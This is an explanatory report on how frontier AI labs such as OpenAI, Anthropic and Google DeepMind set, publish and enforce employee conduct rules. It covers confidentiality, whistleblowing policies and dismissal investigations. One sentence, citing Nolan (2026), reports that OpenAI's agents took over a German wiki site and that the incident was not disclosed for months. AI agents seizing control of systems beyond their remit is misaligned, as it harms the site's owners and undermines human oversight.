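# Employee conduct rules at frontier AI labs: how they are enforced and what is disclosed about firings

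## How AI labs employ and dismiss people

Frontier AI labs are companies that develop the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They set rules for employee conduct in written policies, handbooks and contracts, and they dismiss people who break them. Outsiders seldom learn much about these dismissals. In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if a specified event happens. OpenAI disclosed neither the employee's name nor the trades, according to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees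 fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). It did not publish the information.

### At-will employment and its limits

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters in California, where employment is at-will by default, meaning an employer may dismiss someone without giving a reason, so long as the reason is not unlawful. Under the California Labor Code's *Section 2922* (2024), either party may end a job of no specified term "on notice to the other". The California Supreme Court, in *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc* (2000), read this to mean that the employer needs no cause and must follow no procedure apart from giving notice. So a lab in San Francisco can dismiss an employee for leaking without proving the leak, holding a hearing, or even having had a rule against leaking.

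But an employer and employee can agree otherwise, and the *Guz* case shows how that may happen without anyone signing a special contract. John Guz had worked for the engineering company Bechtel for more than twenty years when it closed his six-person unit and laid him off. He argued that his long service, raises, good reviews and the company's written personnel policies added up to a promise to dismiss him only for good cause. The court gave little weight to the service and reviews, which are not on their own a promise about the future, and more weight to the written policies. When an employer gives its staff formal policies and they reasonably rely on them, a court may treat those policies as terms of the contract, even if the handbook says everyone is employed at will. Guz still lost on the closure of his unit, because nothing in Bechtel's policies limited its freedom to reorganise.

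If an AI lab's handbook promises a warning before dismissal, the lab could be obliged to give one. It probably has no such obligation if the handbook promises nothing and stresses at-will status. ALFA International's *Labor & Employment*, a guide from a network of law firms, advises companies to put a strong at-will statement in the handbook.

Other limits apply regardless of the contract. An employer may not dismiss someone for a discriminatory reason, or for a reason that violates fundamental public policy, such as the employee's refusal to commit a crime. Daniel Foley, an executive whose suit against his former employer reached the California Supreme Court in 1988, claimed that his dismissal violated public policy and broke an implied promise. A dismissed researcher could make both claims today. The law also forbids retaliation, which means punishing someone for raising a concern or making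 a report that the law protects.

Because of these exceptions, companies usually have a reason ready even when the law doesn't require one to fire someone. CalChamber's *May I fire someone based on at-will status?*, advice from California's chamber of commerce to its members, warns that an employer who relies on at-will status alone has little protection against most wrongful termination suits or charges of discrimination or retaliation. A documented breach of a written rule is a much better defence. A lab therefore has a legal motive to investigate and name a rule whether its case is strong or weak, so outsiders can infer little from the fact that it named one.

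Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and British employees with enough service can challenge an unfair dismissal before an employment tribunal and ask for written reasons. The qualifying period for both rights falls from two years to six months on 1 January 2027, according to *Unfair dismissal rights*, a page of UK government guidance. The written reasons go to the employee, not the public.

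### The confidentiality agreement

At-will status governs how the job ends, while a separate confidentiality agreement covers what the employee knows and remains in force afterwards. Confidential information is information that a contract or policy forbids staff to disclose or to use outside their work. Disclosure and use are different breaches. An employee who uses confidential information to bet on a launch date has used it for private gain, even without telling anyone. The three researchers were accused of disclosing information to an outside organisation.

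In a January 2026 post on how staff may raise concerns, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising a concern from revealing trade secrets. Its confidentiality agreements prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, which the company justified by citing the technology's implications for US national security. It made one exception, for protected disclosures, which are reports that the law forbids an employer to punish because of what they contain and who receives them. An employee can therefore give a document to a government agency in circumstances where giving it to a newspaper would break the agreement.

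By their own account, labs differ in how far such agreements restrict talk about safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) collects companies' answers to a questionnaire from the institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety. One question was whether their agreements contain confidentiality clauses, or non-disparagement clauses (which forbid criticism of the company), that could deter people from disclosing AI risks. OpenAI answered that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures but do not restrict internal reports or reports to regulators. Google DeepMind chose the same option. Anthropic answered that it includes no such restrictions. This can hardly mean that its staff may publish trade secrets, since the question covered only clauses that could deter safety warnings.

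OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's answers don't cover outside safety researchers, who are neither colleagues nor regulators. Labs permit some, such as the non-profit METR, to examine their models or incidents as third-party evaluators. What an employee may tell these evaluators depends on the terms of the lab's permission.

### Dismissal, resignation and negotiated exit

A job can end through dismissal by the employer, resignation by the employee, or a negotiated exit, in which both sides sign a separation agreement. Under such an agreement, the employee typically gives up legal claims in return for money or some other benefit, and sometimes also promises to stay silent.

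The people who left OpenAI in the spring of 2024 included Jan Leike, a leader of its safety work, who announced that he had resigned, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the company had reportedly fired for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). Both departures could be described as part of an exodus of safety staff, but only Aschenbrenner's raises any question about conduct rules.

Companies' wording can blur the difference between a dismissal and an agreed departure. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had "parted ways" with the three researchers, which could describe either, and CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) repeated the phrase in its headline. But OpenAI had dismissed them. Its statement also cited an investigation and a breach of policy, and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)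 called the event a firing.

Negotiated exits are the hardest for outsiders to interpret. The agreement may forbid the parties to talk about it, so a former employee's silence is poor evidence that nothing went wrong. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed would breach it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the passage and the reply from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman conceded that the old exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and called it a mistake. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity (the stake an employee has already earned). In the 2025 questionnaire, OpenAI reported no non-disparagement clauses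 except where a departing employee and the company had each agreed not to criticise the other.

### Who decides inside a lab

The full Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) published in January shows who handles conduct there. A complaint can start with a manager, human resources (HR), the legal department or Compliance, the team that checks whether the company follows the law and its own rules. Compliance also runs an anonymous hotline. If the complaint contains a credible allegation, the investigation is usually led by Compliance, Employee Relations (which deals with disputes and behaviour at work), Security, or the lawyers attached to Security. The investigator discusses the findings with HR, then agrees on the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager".

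Staff may notify the board of directors' Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegations are. The policy does not require them to, so managers and the departments that support them can presumably handle a dismissal without involving the board.

Concerns about AI safety follow a separate process. Compliance reviews them with technical experts and may pass them to senior leadership, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation but a check that the right people are making decisions with enough information. If an employee who had raised a safety concern was also accused of misconduct, different people would therefore handle the two matters. ABC News reported that the three researchers addressed their published letter about their dismissal to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, but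 the policy gives the safety bodies no role in discipline.

How a dismissal is classified may also matter at board level. OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, after reaching agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows those agreements, counts 20 concessions in them. It considers the most important to be that directors must weigh only the company's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. Directors who took up the dismissal of a safety researcher would therefore have to disregard those interests if it was a security decision, but not if it was an ordinary personnel matter.

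It is harder to tell who can dismiss an employee at the other labs. A Future of Life Institute survey asked who oversees the whistleblowing function, which receives reports of wrongdoing, but receiving reports is a different power from imposing discipline. OpenAI named the board or its audit committee alongside compliance, legal and HR, while xAI named only its compliance and legal department. Staff at xAI could report to a manager, the legal department, HR or a public authority. Staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI could also report to board members and an independent third party. Anthropic had a whistleblowing policy but had not published it at the time of the survey. All four companies said the function can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without permission. The published answers do not include Meta's.

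### Why outsiders take an interest

Dismissals for breaking rules go unnoticed outside most companies, but those at AI labs draw attention, partly because lab staff may learn of dangers before outsiders do. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, recalls that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) took over a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew for months and disclosed nothing until independent researchers revealed the incident.

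AI lab employees hold secrets worth money. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* cites the data firm Unusual Whales' analysis of bets on when OpenAI would launch its web browser. Thirteen wallets (blockchain addresses with public trades but unnamed owners) appeared within 40 hours of the unveiling, with bets totaling $309,486. The pattern suggests inside knowledge but doesn't show who had it. Rivals and foreign governments could also use what lab employees know.

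The same confidentiality rule that keeps a launch date from gamblers can also keep people from learning about a dangerous incident that might harm them. So when a lab dismisses someone under that rule and gives no details, outsiders cannot tell which kind of information was involved.

### Three questions that people run together

Public argument about these dismissals tends to combine several disputes. After the news about the three researchers, Congressman Greg Casar wrote in a post that Nolan quotes, "This looks like they're firing whistleblowers. What are they hiding?" Casar was giving his view of what the researchers did, judging the company's response and demanding disclosure.

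Deciding whether an employee broke a rule requires the wording of the rule, a record of what the employee did, and some account of what the employee had permission to do. The whole dispute can be about permission. Tomek Korbak, one of the three, replied, for example, that talking to METR was part of the job.

Whether a dismissal was fair depends on whether it was proportionate to the breach, but an at-will employer does not have to defend its decision as proportionate in court unless one of the exceptions applies. The definition of good cause that the California Supreme Court repeated in *Guz* is still useful for judging fairness. It requires a fair and honest reason, held in good faith, and excludes reasons that are "trivial, capricious, unrelated to business needs or goals, or pretextual". A pretext is a stated reason that hides the real one. Other relevant facts are how much harm the breach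 did, whether the employee meant it, and what happened to colleagues who had done the same. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a group that works on law and AI policy, doubted that any law protected the researchers' reported disclosures. Bullock added that this did not make the firings right or acceptable, and declined to judge them before more facts came out.

Whether a lab should tell the public about a dismissal depends on weighing the interests of people outside the company against the privacy of the person dismissed and the secrets a full account might expose. This is a separate question from whether the employee broke a rule or whether the dismissal was fair. An employee who used inside knowledge of a launch date to place bets may have broken a clear rule and deserved to be dismissed, but the people who lost those bets would still have reason to want the details. A lab might also dismiss someone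 unfairly over an office quarrel that doesn't concern anyone outside the company.

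## What the conduct rules say and who can read them

A lab spreads its conduct rules over several documents. The employment contract and the confidentiality agreement bind each employee individually. A handbook covers everyday matters such as leave and discipline, and a code of conduct sets out general principles for the whole staff. Security and confidentiality policies give detailed rules, such as which messaging apps staff may use, how they must label files, and who can approve sending files outside the company. A policy on raising concerns explains what counts as wrongdoing and how to report it. The security and confidentiality policies matter most when a lab dismisses someone for mishandling information, but outsiders almost never see them.

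### What each lab publishes

OpenAI's public *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) refers staff to a "Behavior Spec", employee handbooks and other company policies that set out the behaviour it expects. It links to a public code of conduct for suppliers but not to the Behavior Spec or the handbooks, and OpenAI does not appear to have published either. Despite the similar name, the Behavior Spec is separate from the Model Spec, a public document that OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how its models behave.

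In December 2025, Anthropic published the part of its whistleblowing rules that covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. This part tells staff where to report a breach but contains little about leaks. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not made public at the time, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for labs to publish such policies. Anthropic also publishes its standard *Independent Contractor Agreement* (2026), but this binds outside consultants, not employees.

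More conduct rules may become public. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for a planned public sale of shares and applied to list on Nasdaq. Nasdaq requires listed companies to have a code of conduct for directors, officers and employees and to make it public.

Google's parent company and Meta are already listed there, and both have public codes. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 review found that Google's code explains how employees and the extended workforce can raise concerns and includes a promise of no retaliation. Meta's code mentions a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, but the institute could not find a public copy. xAI had no public whistleblowing policy and had not explained why.

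In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 company survey, Google described its whistleblowing policy as public, linked to its code of conduct, and added that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. The institute still classed Google DeepMind as having no public policy. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a policy, since the public can read Google's principles but not its detailed procedures.

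In January 2026 AIWI still counted xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the labs that had not published their whistleblowing policies. None of them appears to have done so since.

| Lab | Code of conduct for staff | Policy on raising concerns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No public copy known of the Behavior Spec or handbooks | Public since October 2024, revised January 2026 |
| Anthropic | No public code known | Partly public since December 2025 |
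| Google DeepMind | Google's code is public | Google's code describes the channels; internal policies are private |
| Meta | Public | Private, though the public code mentions it |
| xAI | No public code known | Private |

European rules put mild pressure on labs to publish their policies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, according to METR. Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) cites one of the code's examples of a healthy risk culture, which is telling workers about the whistleblower protection policy every year and making it easy to find, for instance on the company's website. The example does not require publication and covers only whistleblower protection, so a lab could follow it fully and still keep its rules on leaks private.

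### What OpenAI counts as misconduct

OpenAI's 2026 policy is the most detailed public list of what a frontier lab forbids its staff to do. It defines misconduct as conduct that violates the law or company policy, or that creates a health and safety risk at work. It then gives non-exhaustive lists of examples in twelve categories, from bribery to bullying. Five categories deal with information. One, "Privacy", covers misuse or improper handling of data about staff, customers or users, and the other four mostly concern the company's own information.

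The "Confidential Information" category covers unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, and the use of a former employer's confidential documents at OpenAI. The policy does not specify who can authorise a disclosure or whether an evaluator that OpenAI brings in counts as a third party.

"Security" is wider. Its examples include improper access to systems, bypassing access controls, mishandling restricted data, and exfiltration (moving internal information out of the company's systems). An employee could mishandle restricted data without any outsider seeing it, perhaps by saving it in a folder the whole company can open. The policy does not define restricted data.

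The rules mention communication channels twice. "Security" violations include creating or using alternative channels without permission, and "Business Records" violations include using channels the company has not approved, along with failing to keep records for a legal case. Two plausible reasons for the rule are that an unapproved app may be insecure and that the company may be unable to retrieve the messages later. In either case, an employee who moves a work conversation to a private messaging app may break the rule even if the messages contain nothing confidential.

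The policy's use of "theft" includes things that many people would not call theft. It covers taking documents outside OpenAI's IT system, unless the law protects the employee in doing so. This includes an engineer who emails a design document to a home account to read at the weekend. It also covers using the company's information, money or other property for personal purposes. An employee who uses inside knowledge to bet on a launch date does this, although the policy doesn't mention trading or prediction markets.

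OpenAI's list of misconduct includes breaches of its own AI safety policies only if they are intentional, but the entries on restricted data and disclosure have no such limit. Read literally, the list covers an employee who carelessly mishandles restricted data but not one who carelessly breaks an internal safety policy. Managers could still discipline either employee, because the general definition is broad enough to include both.

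The policy also leaves most penalties open. It names dismissal as a possible penalty only for retaliation. For all other violations, including leaks, it refers to "any disciplinary action" without giving a range of penalties.

The exception for protected disclosures covers reports to any outside authority, such as a regulator, the police or Congress, and staff do not have to tell OpenAI first. An appendix for the European Union adds that the law there may protect disclosures to the media or civil society organisations in limited circumstances, such as when the employee reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. The main text has no equivalent for American staff, and the authorities it lists are all public bodies, not private evaluators such as METR.

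### How the list has changed since 2024

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* grew from three pages in 2024 to thirteen in 2026. The 2024 entry on security listed only misuse of OpenAI's systems, leaks and misappropriation of data. The 2026 version added entries on restricted data, communication channels, access controls and documents outside the IT system.

The entry on AI safety became narrower at the same time. In 2024 it covered any violation of company policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI, whether or not it was intentional. The 2026 entry covers only intentional violations. OpenAI may not have changed the underlying rules, since both lists only give examples and the 2024 handbook may already have banned unapproved messaging apps. But a job applicant would learn far more about how OpenAI expects staff to handle information from the 2026 public text than from the 2024 version.

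Other changes help people who report problems. The 2026 policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns, defines good faith and sets deadlines for replying to reports. It also adds Congress and the California Attorney General to the named authorities. But it omits the 2024 version's express ban on staff trying to identify anyone who used the anonymous hotline. OpenAI instead promises that it cannot access the metadata that would reveal who a reporter is.

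### What the outside assessments measured

AIWI had reviewed the 2024 policy and made 13 recommendations. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI's preliminary assessment, found that the new version significantly or partially addressed eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. AIWI welcomed the larger role for the Compliance team, the separate category for safety concerns and the deadlines. It still found no appeal process, no details to show that Compliance is independent of executives and the legal department, and no commitment to report on how well the system works. AIWI had discussed its criticisms with OpenAI, which replied that a revision was already under way, so it is hard to know how much the criticisms contributed to the new version.

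AIWI also doubted that employees could enforce the policy's promises. In its view, an internal policy creates no legal rights unless the company explicitly grants them and the employment contract does not take them away, and American tech companies normally include at-will disclaimers that preserve management's discretion. This is somewhat stricter than the *Guz* decision, in which the California Supreme Court accepted that formal policies can become part of a contract. Under either view, an employee who relies on the policy's promises may have to persuade a court that they are binding, while OpenAI can dismiss someone for breaking its prohibitions without going to court.

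The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored each lab out of 10 on 29 criteria. Google DeepMind averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The top three scored very differently on some criteria. OpenAI scored 10 for making its policy accessible, while Google DeepMind scored 2 and Anthropic 0. On the range of people the policy protects, Google DeepMind and Anthropic scored 10 and OpenAI 3.

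The second comparison is less reliable than the first. In the survey, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported protecting former employees, research collaborators and people who help a whistleblower, whereas OpenAI reported protecting only current employees and contractors. Outsiders could check only OpenAI's answer against a published text, so the small differences in the overall averages mean little. The low marks for procedure are more informative. Every company scored zero for a formal right to appeal the outcome of an investigation.

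In its survey, the institute asked which concerns each company's whistleblowing policy covers. One option was misleading communications about AI capabilities to outsiders such as regulators, the public or evaluators. Anthropic and Google DeepMind selected it, while OpenAI selected only the other four options. OpenAI's 2026 policy also doesn't include it among the examples of AI safety concerns, though an employee could presumably still report such conduct if it broke a law or another company policy.

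Neither organisation tested whether the rules on leaks are precise enough to follow. The closest criterion was the institute's "Broad but clear material scope", which measures whether staff can tell what they may report, not what they may disclose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each scored 8 on it, though OpenAI's score predates the 2026 policy. A newer edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), gives Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+, but each grade combines four indicators, so the grades don't show whether the rules on leaks are precise enough.

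### Four tests of a fair rule

Enforcing a rule against an employee is fair if the employee had notice of the rule, the rule is precise, the lab applies it consistently and the penalty is proportionate. At-will employment does not require a lab to meet these standards.

Notice means that the employee could have known about the rule before acting. A rule can pass this test without being public, as long as staff can see it. But posting it on an internal website may not be enough. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an appeal to the labs, draws on interviews with current and former staff and contractors, a large share of whom did not know about or understand their company's whistleblowing system. AIWI is campaigning on the issue and gives no figures for these interviews, and people may know the rules on leaks better than the rules on reporting. Even so, a lab that relies on notice should be able to show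 that it trained the employee on the rule or at least sent it to them.

A conduct rule is precise if a reasonable employee could tell in advance whether an act is allowed. It doesn't have to list every case, and some judgement is unavoidable, but it is too vague if two careful employees who know the same facts would often reach opposite answers.

Consistent application means that people who commit the same breach get similar treatment, whatever their rank or opinions. This is the hardest test for outsiders to apply, because they would need to know about employees who received only a warning or no penalty. None of the six AI companies that AIWI rates publishes the results of its whistleblowing system, such as the number of reports and how they ended. AIWI also cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. A lab could publish similar totals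 for breaches of its information rules without naming anyone.

A proportionate penalty reflects the harm, the employee's intent and any earlier warnings. Dismissal is easy to justify for selling a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but hard to justify for emailing oneself a lunch rota, although both involve taking something outside the IT system.

### Three invented cases

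In a statement that ABC News quoted, OpenAI accused the three researchers it dismissed in autumn 2026 of violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The published policy has no category with that name, and the closest entries are mishandling restricted data and unauthorised disclosure to third parties. Three invented cases, which do not describe what the researchers did, show how much guidance an employee would get from those entries.

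Suppose an engineer forwards a document marked as restricted to a friend at another company without authorisation. The published wording is clear enough here, because the friend is a third party and the marking gave the engineer notice. The lab would still have to choose a fair penalty, and it might reasonably treat a harmless seating plan differently from a description of a new training method.

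A redacted summary is harder. A researcher writes up an internal experiment, removes the names and figures, and sends the summary to an evaluator that the lab has hired. Whether this breaks the rule depends on facts that the public policy does not supply:

- whether "restricted" describes a file or the information in it
- whether removing details is enough to lift the restriction, and who decides that
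- whether the evaluator's contract covers this experiment
- whether the researcher needed approval for each exchange or had general permission to work with the evaluator

The researcher may believe in good faith that the summary is safe and be wrong, since details that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. The lab may also have approved similar summaries before, which would make a dismissal look inconsistent. A version of this dispute has already arisen. According to the dismissed researchers' letter, one of them, Mikita Balesni, had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Their account does not establish whether OpenAI's rules allowed staff to make that judgement themselves.

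In the last case, a researcher has coffee with the evaluator and suggests asking the lab about a particular training run. The researcher shares no documents or results, but the evaluator now knows where to look. A strict reader would call the hint a disclosure, though someone else might call it a normal part of helping an evaluator do its job. The entry on restricted data hardly helps, because it is unclear what data the researcher handled. If the same hint had gone through an unapproved messaging app, the lab could point to the rule on channels and avoid the harder question of whether the content was allowed.

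The published rules therefore settle the case of the forwarded document, leave the summary to internal policies, and give almost no guidance on the conversation. OpenAI's internal policies may well be clearer. The company calls them clear, which could be fair if they contain definitions, examples and a list of people who can approve disclosures, but outsiders cannot check this.

### Broad or precise wording

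It makes sense to write such rules broadly because new ways of misusing information keep appearing, and a list of them would always be out of date. For example, OpenAI's ban on using company information for personal purposes applies to bets on a prediction market without mentioning them. A narrow rule is also easier to get around. If it banned only sending documents, an employee could read one aloud over the phone.

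Security is another reason, because a detailed public list of restricted projects would show a rival or a foreign intelligence service what to look for. Even a private list could help someone who stole it. Small pieces of information can also add up to a large secret, so a lab may not know in advance which pieces will matter.

The main objection to vague rules is that staff cannot tell what is prohibited. Cautious employees will then avoid some conduct that is allowed, and may withhold information the lab wants them to share. This is a particular problem in safety work, where an evaluator depends on frank answers from the people who know the model. Vague rules also give managers too much discretion. If most researchers have at some point used the wrong app or talked loosely about a project, the company can find a breach by almost anyone it wants to dismiss.

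Broad wording can also be illegal. According to the Future of Life Institute's track record for Meta, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses at the company were unlawful because they were too broad. The Board is the federal agency that protects employees' right to act together.

Security is a strong reason to keep the list of restricted projects private, but a much weaker reason to withhold the definition of restricted data or the job title of the person who can approve a disclosure. AIWI similarly argues that whistleblowing policies contain procedures, not trade secrets. Publishing has drawbacks, since lawyers must review the text and critics may misread it, but these are small for a company that already publishes thirteen pages on raising concerns.

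A broad rule is much fairer if staff can get a quick and binding answer before they act. OpenAI's policy encourages employees to report a colleague's behaviour even if they are unsure whether it is misconduct, and it directs questions about the policy to Compliance. It has no procedure for employees who want to know whether they are allowed to share something. The internal rules may contain one, in which case a researcher who skipped it has a weak excuse. Otherwise, staff have to guess what they can share, and the lab can dismiss them if they guess wrong.

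## How an internal investigation becomes a dismissal

When a lab suspects that someone has broken its rules, it usually starts an internal investigation, in which the company or lawyers it hires try to find out what happened. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* gives the most detailed public description of how a frontier lab does this. OpenAI wrote the policy for employees who report problems, so it explains far more about how the company treats them than about how it treats the people they accuse.

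### The path of a misconduct report

Suppose an OpenAI employee tells the Compliance team that a colleague has been sending internal documents to a friend at another company. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to an investigating team. A suspected leak would probably go to Security or the company's lawyers. A report that is too vague to investigate may go no further.

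The policy sets no threshold of seriousness for notifying the board's Audit Committee. The previous version (OpenAI, 2024) was slightly more definite because it described a process for sending certain categories of concern directly to the committee.

The investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved. Then the investigator, or another suitable team, tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or a company policy. After discussing the findings with HR and anyone else who needs to know, the investigator reports to a manager "for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". Alignment presumably means agreement, but the policy doesn't specify who decides if they disagree, for example if the investigator finds a minor slip and the manager wants a dismissal. The manager could be the accused employee's boss.

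OpenAI promises the person who made the report an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances, though the investigation can take longer. When the matter closes, the company tells that person as much about the outcome as privacy and its legal duties allow. After complaints about retaliation, discrimination or harassment, it may contact them again 30 to 45 days later to ask whether they need support or have suffered retaliation.

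The policy sets no date by which the accused employee must learn of the allegation, so an investigator could work for weeks before the first interview. Some secrecy is reasonable at the start, since an employee who is warned may delete messages. It is harder to justify once the investigator has copies of the evidence.

Leak investigations can also begin without a colleague's report, such as when a newspaper prints confidential information or monitoring software flags a large download. OpenAI published these steps for handling reports, so its security team may follow a different procedure when it opens an inquiry itself.

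### When the concern is about a model

When someone raises a concern about AI safety, OpenAI reviews how it is making the relevant decision, but nobody has to decide whether the concern is correct. Compliance and the experts it consults may escalate the issue, or they may conclude that the right people are already dealing with it and take no further action. The policy sets no deadline for these reviews, and OpenAI warns employees in it that they may not be completely satisfied with the result. OpenAI states that the process is not a formal investigation.

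Keeping such concerns apart from misconduct makes sense because whether a model is safe enough to release is often a matter of judgement, and researchers should be able to argue about it without putting each other under investigation. But some reports belong in both categories. An employee who says a team deliberately skipped a required safety test is raising a safety concern and accusing colleagues of misconduct. How Compliance classifies the report may determine whether anyone interviews the team.

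Under the two processes, if a researcher who worries about a model shows the evidence to an outsider, the company would investigate the sharing and reach a finding on it, but might never decide whether the worry was justified.

### Safeguards for the accused

British employers have a more developed standard to follow, the *Code of Practice on discipline and grievance procedures* (2015) from Acas, a public body that helps resolve disputes at work. An employer isn't liable merely for ignoring the code, but employment tribunals take it into account and can raise or lower an award by up to 25% if one side unreasonably failed to follow it.

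| Safeguard | OpenAI's published policy | Acas code |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | None stated | None stated |
| Access to the evidence | None stated | Employer normally supplies copies of written evidence before the hearing |
| Reply before the decision | Investigator interviews "those involved"; no right to answer the allegations | Hearing at which the employee can answer, ask questions and call witnesses |
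| Companion | None stated | A colleague or trade union representative may attend the hearing |
| Separate decision-maker | Investigator and manager agree the outcome | Different people investigate and hold the hearing, where practicable |
| Reasons | None promised to the accused | Employer gives the decision in writing and explains the reasons for a dismissal |
| Appeal | None stated | Yes, if possible to a manager with no earlier part in the case |

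OpenAI's published policy promises to be fair to the subjects of reports, but the promise is hard to apply because the policy lists none of the steps that would make it concrete. The company's handbooks may give the accused more protection.

A right to reply is of little use to an employee who doesn't know the allegation. If a log shows that an engineer copied a folder at midnight, the engineer may have a good explanation, such as a manager's request for a backup, but will give it only if the investigator mentions the folder. A lab sometimes has good reason to withhold evidence that would expose an informant or reveal how the monitoring works, but it could usually still describe the allegation in enough detail for the employee to answer it.

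California gives some employees a right to see an investigator's report, but the right does not cover a researcher accused of leaking a training method. Micheli (2023), in *Investigations of Employees in California*, explains that it applies to reports by licensed "shopping investigators", who typically pose as customers to test staff. An employer must give the employee a copy before imposing discipline based on such a report.

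A written reason for dismissal makes it harder for an employer to change its account later. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, said the company gave its reason orally and not in writing (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). At-will employment probably allowed OpenAI to do this.

A lab that suspects someone of stealing model weights can suspend them and cut off their access while everyone prepares for a hearing. This weakens the best argument against hearings and appeals, which is that they are slow, because the lab doesn't have to leave the person logged in for weeks. Acas allows a short suspension on pay, provided the employer makes clear that it isn't a punishment. Acas also expects a fair process before any dismissal, even for gross misconduct, which may justify dismissal without notice for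 a first offence.

In July 2026, Acas opened a consultation on a revised *Code of Practice on disciplinary and grievance procedures* (Acas, 2026), which would add guidance on when to suspend people. The draft would allow suspension where the law requires it, or where the employer reasonably believes it would protect the investigation, the organisation, other staff or the accused. A lab with a credible suspicion of a serious leak could easily meet that test.

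The 2015 code also covers what to do when the accused employee has a complaint of their own, which OpenAI's policy leaves open. An employer may pause the disciplinary case to deal with the complaint, or handle both together if they are related.

### How sure the employer must be

A standard of proof is the level of certainty a decision-maker needs before finding that something happened. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and civil courts usually ask whether the claim is more likely true than not. OpenAI's policy contains neither phrase.

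The standard of proof can decide a leak case. Suppose twelve people had access to a document that reached a journalist, one of them must have leaked it, and nothing else points to anyone. Each person has a one in twelve chance, or about 8%, of being the leaker. If logs then show that only two of them opened the document that week, and the lab can rule out the others, the chance for each rises to 50%, which is still not "more likely than not". A lab that applied this civil standard would have to keep investigating, but an at-will employer could dismiss both, even though it knows that one is innocent.

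Employees whose contracts require good cause for dismissal are in a stronger position. In *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall*, a 1998 case about an executive accused of sexual harassment, the California Supreme Court set the test for good cause when the facts are disputed. The jury decides whether the employer reasonably concluded, after an appropriate investigation, that the misconduct occurred, and doesn't have to decide whether it actually did. The court expected an appropriate investigation to include notice of the allegation and a chance to respond.

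An employer can be wrong about the facts and still win in court, as long as it investigated properly. That seems a fair compromise, because companies cannot compel witnesses as courts can. But most lab employees can't hold their employer to this standard unless they first show that it promised to dismiss them only for good cause.

A lab could also use different standards of evidence for different steps. Reasonable suspicion might be enough to suspend someone's access to sensitive systems, because the lab can restore it the next day. Dismissal for leaking should require stronger evidence because it is much harder to undo, especially in an industry with few employers.

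### Logs, accounts and interviews

The company already has most of the evidence. According to the California law firm Shouse Law, employers in the state can generally examine work email, computer use, business calls, voicemail, and texts on company phones. AI labs have particular reason to keep detailed records. In an update on its safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) reported significant investment in "insider threat safeguards" to protect its research systems and unreleased model weights, but it didn't disclose what those safeguards record.

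An access log typically shows which account opened a file and when. It cannot show whether the account's owner was at the keyboard, why they wanted the file, or whether a manager had approved it. It also does not record some leaks, such as a photograph of a screen or a conversation. An investigator who finds that one person opened the leaked document still needs evidence that the person leaked it.

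Interviews can fill some of these gaps, though witnesses misremember and may want to deflect suspicion from themselves. The accused may prefer to say nothing without a lawyer, but they can be dismissed for refusing to answer. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), an employment law guide, cites a 1994 California case in which a defence contractor was investigating possible security breaches. The court held that the company could dismiss an employee who refused to cooperate without a lawyer present. The constitutional right against self-incrimination didn't protect the employee, because a private company was asking the questions, not the government.

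### Requests to inspect a personal phone

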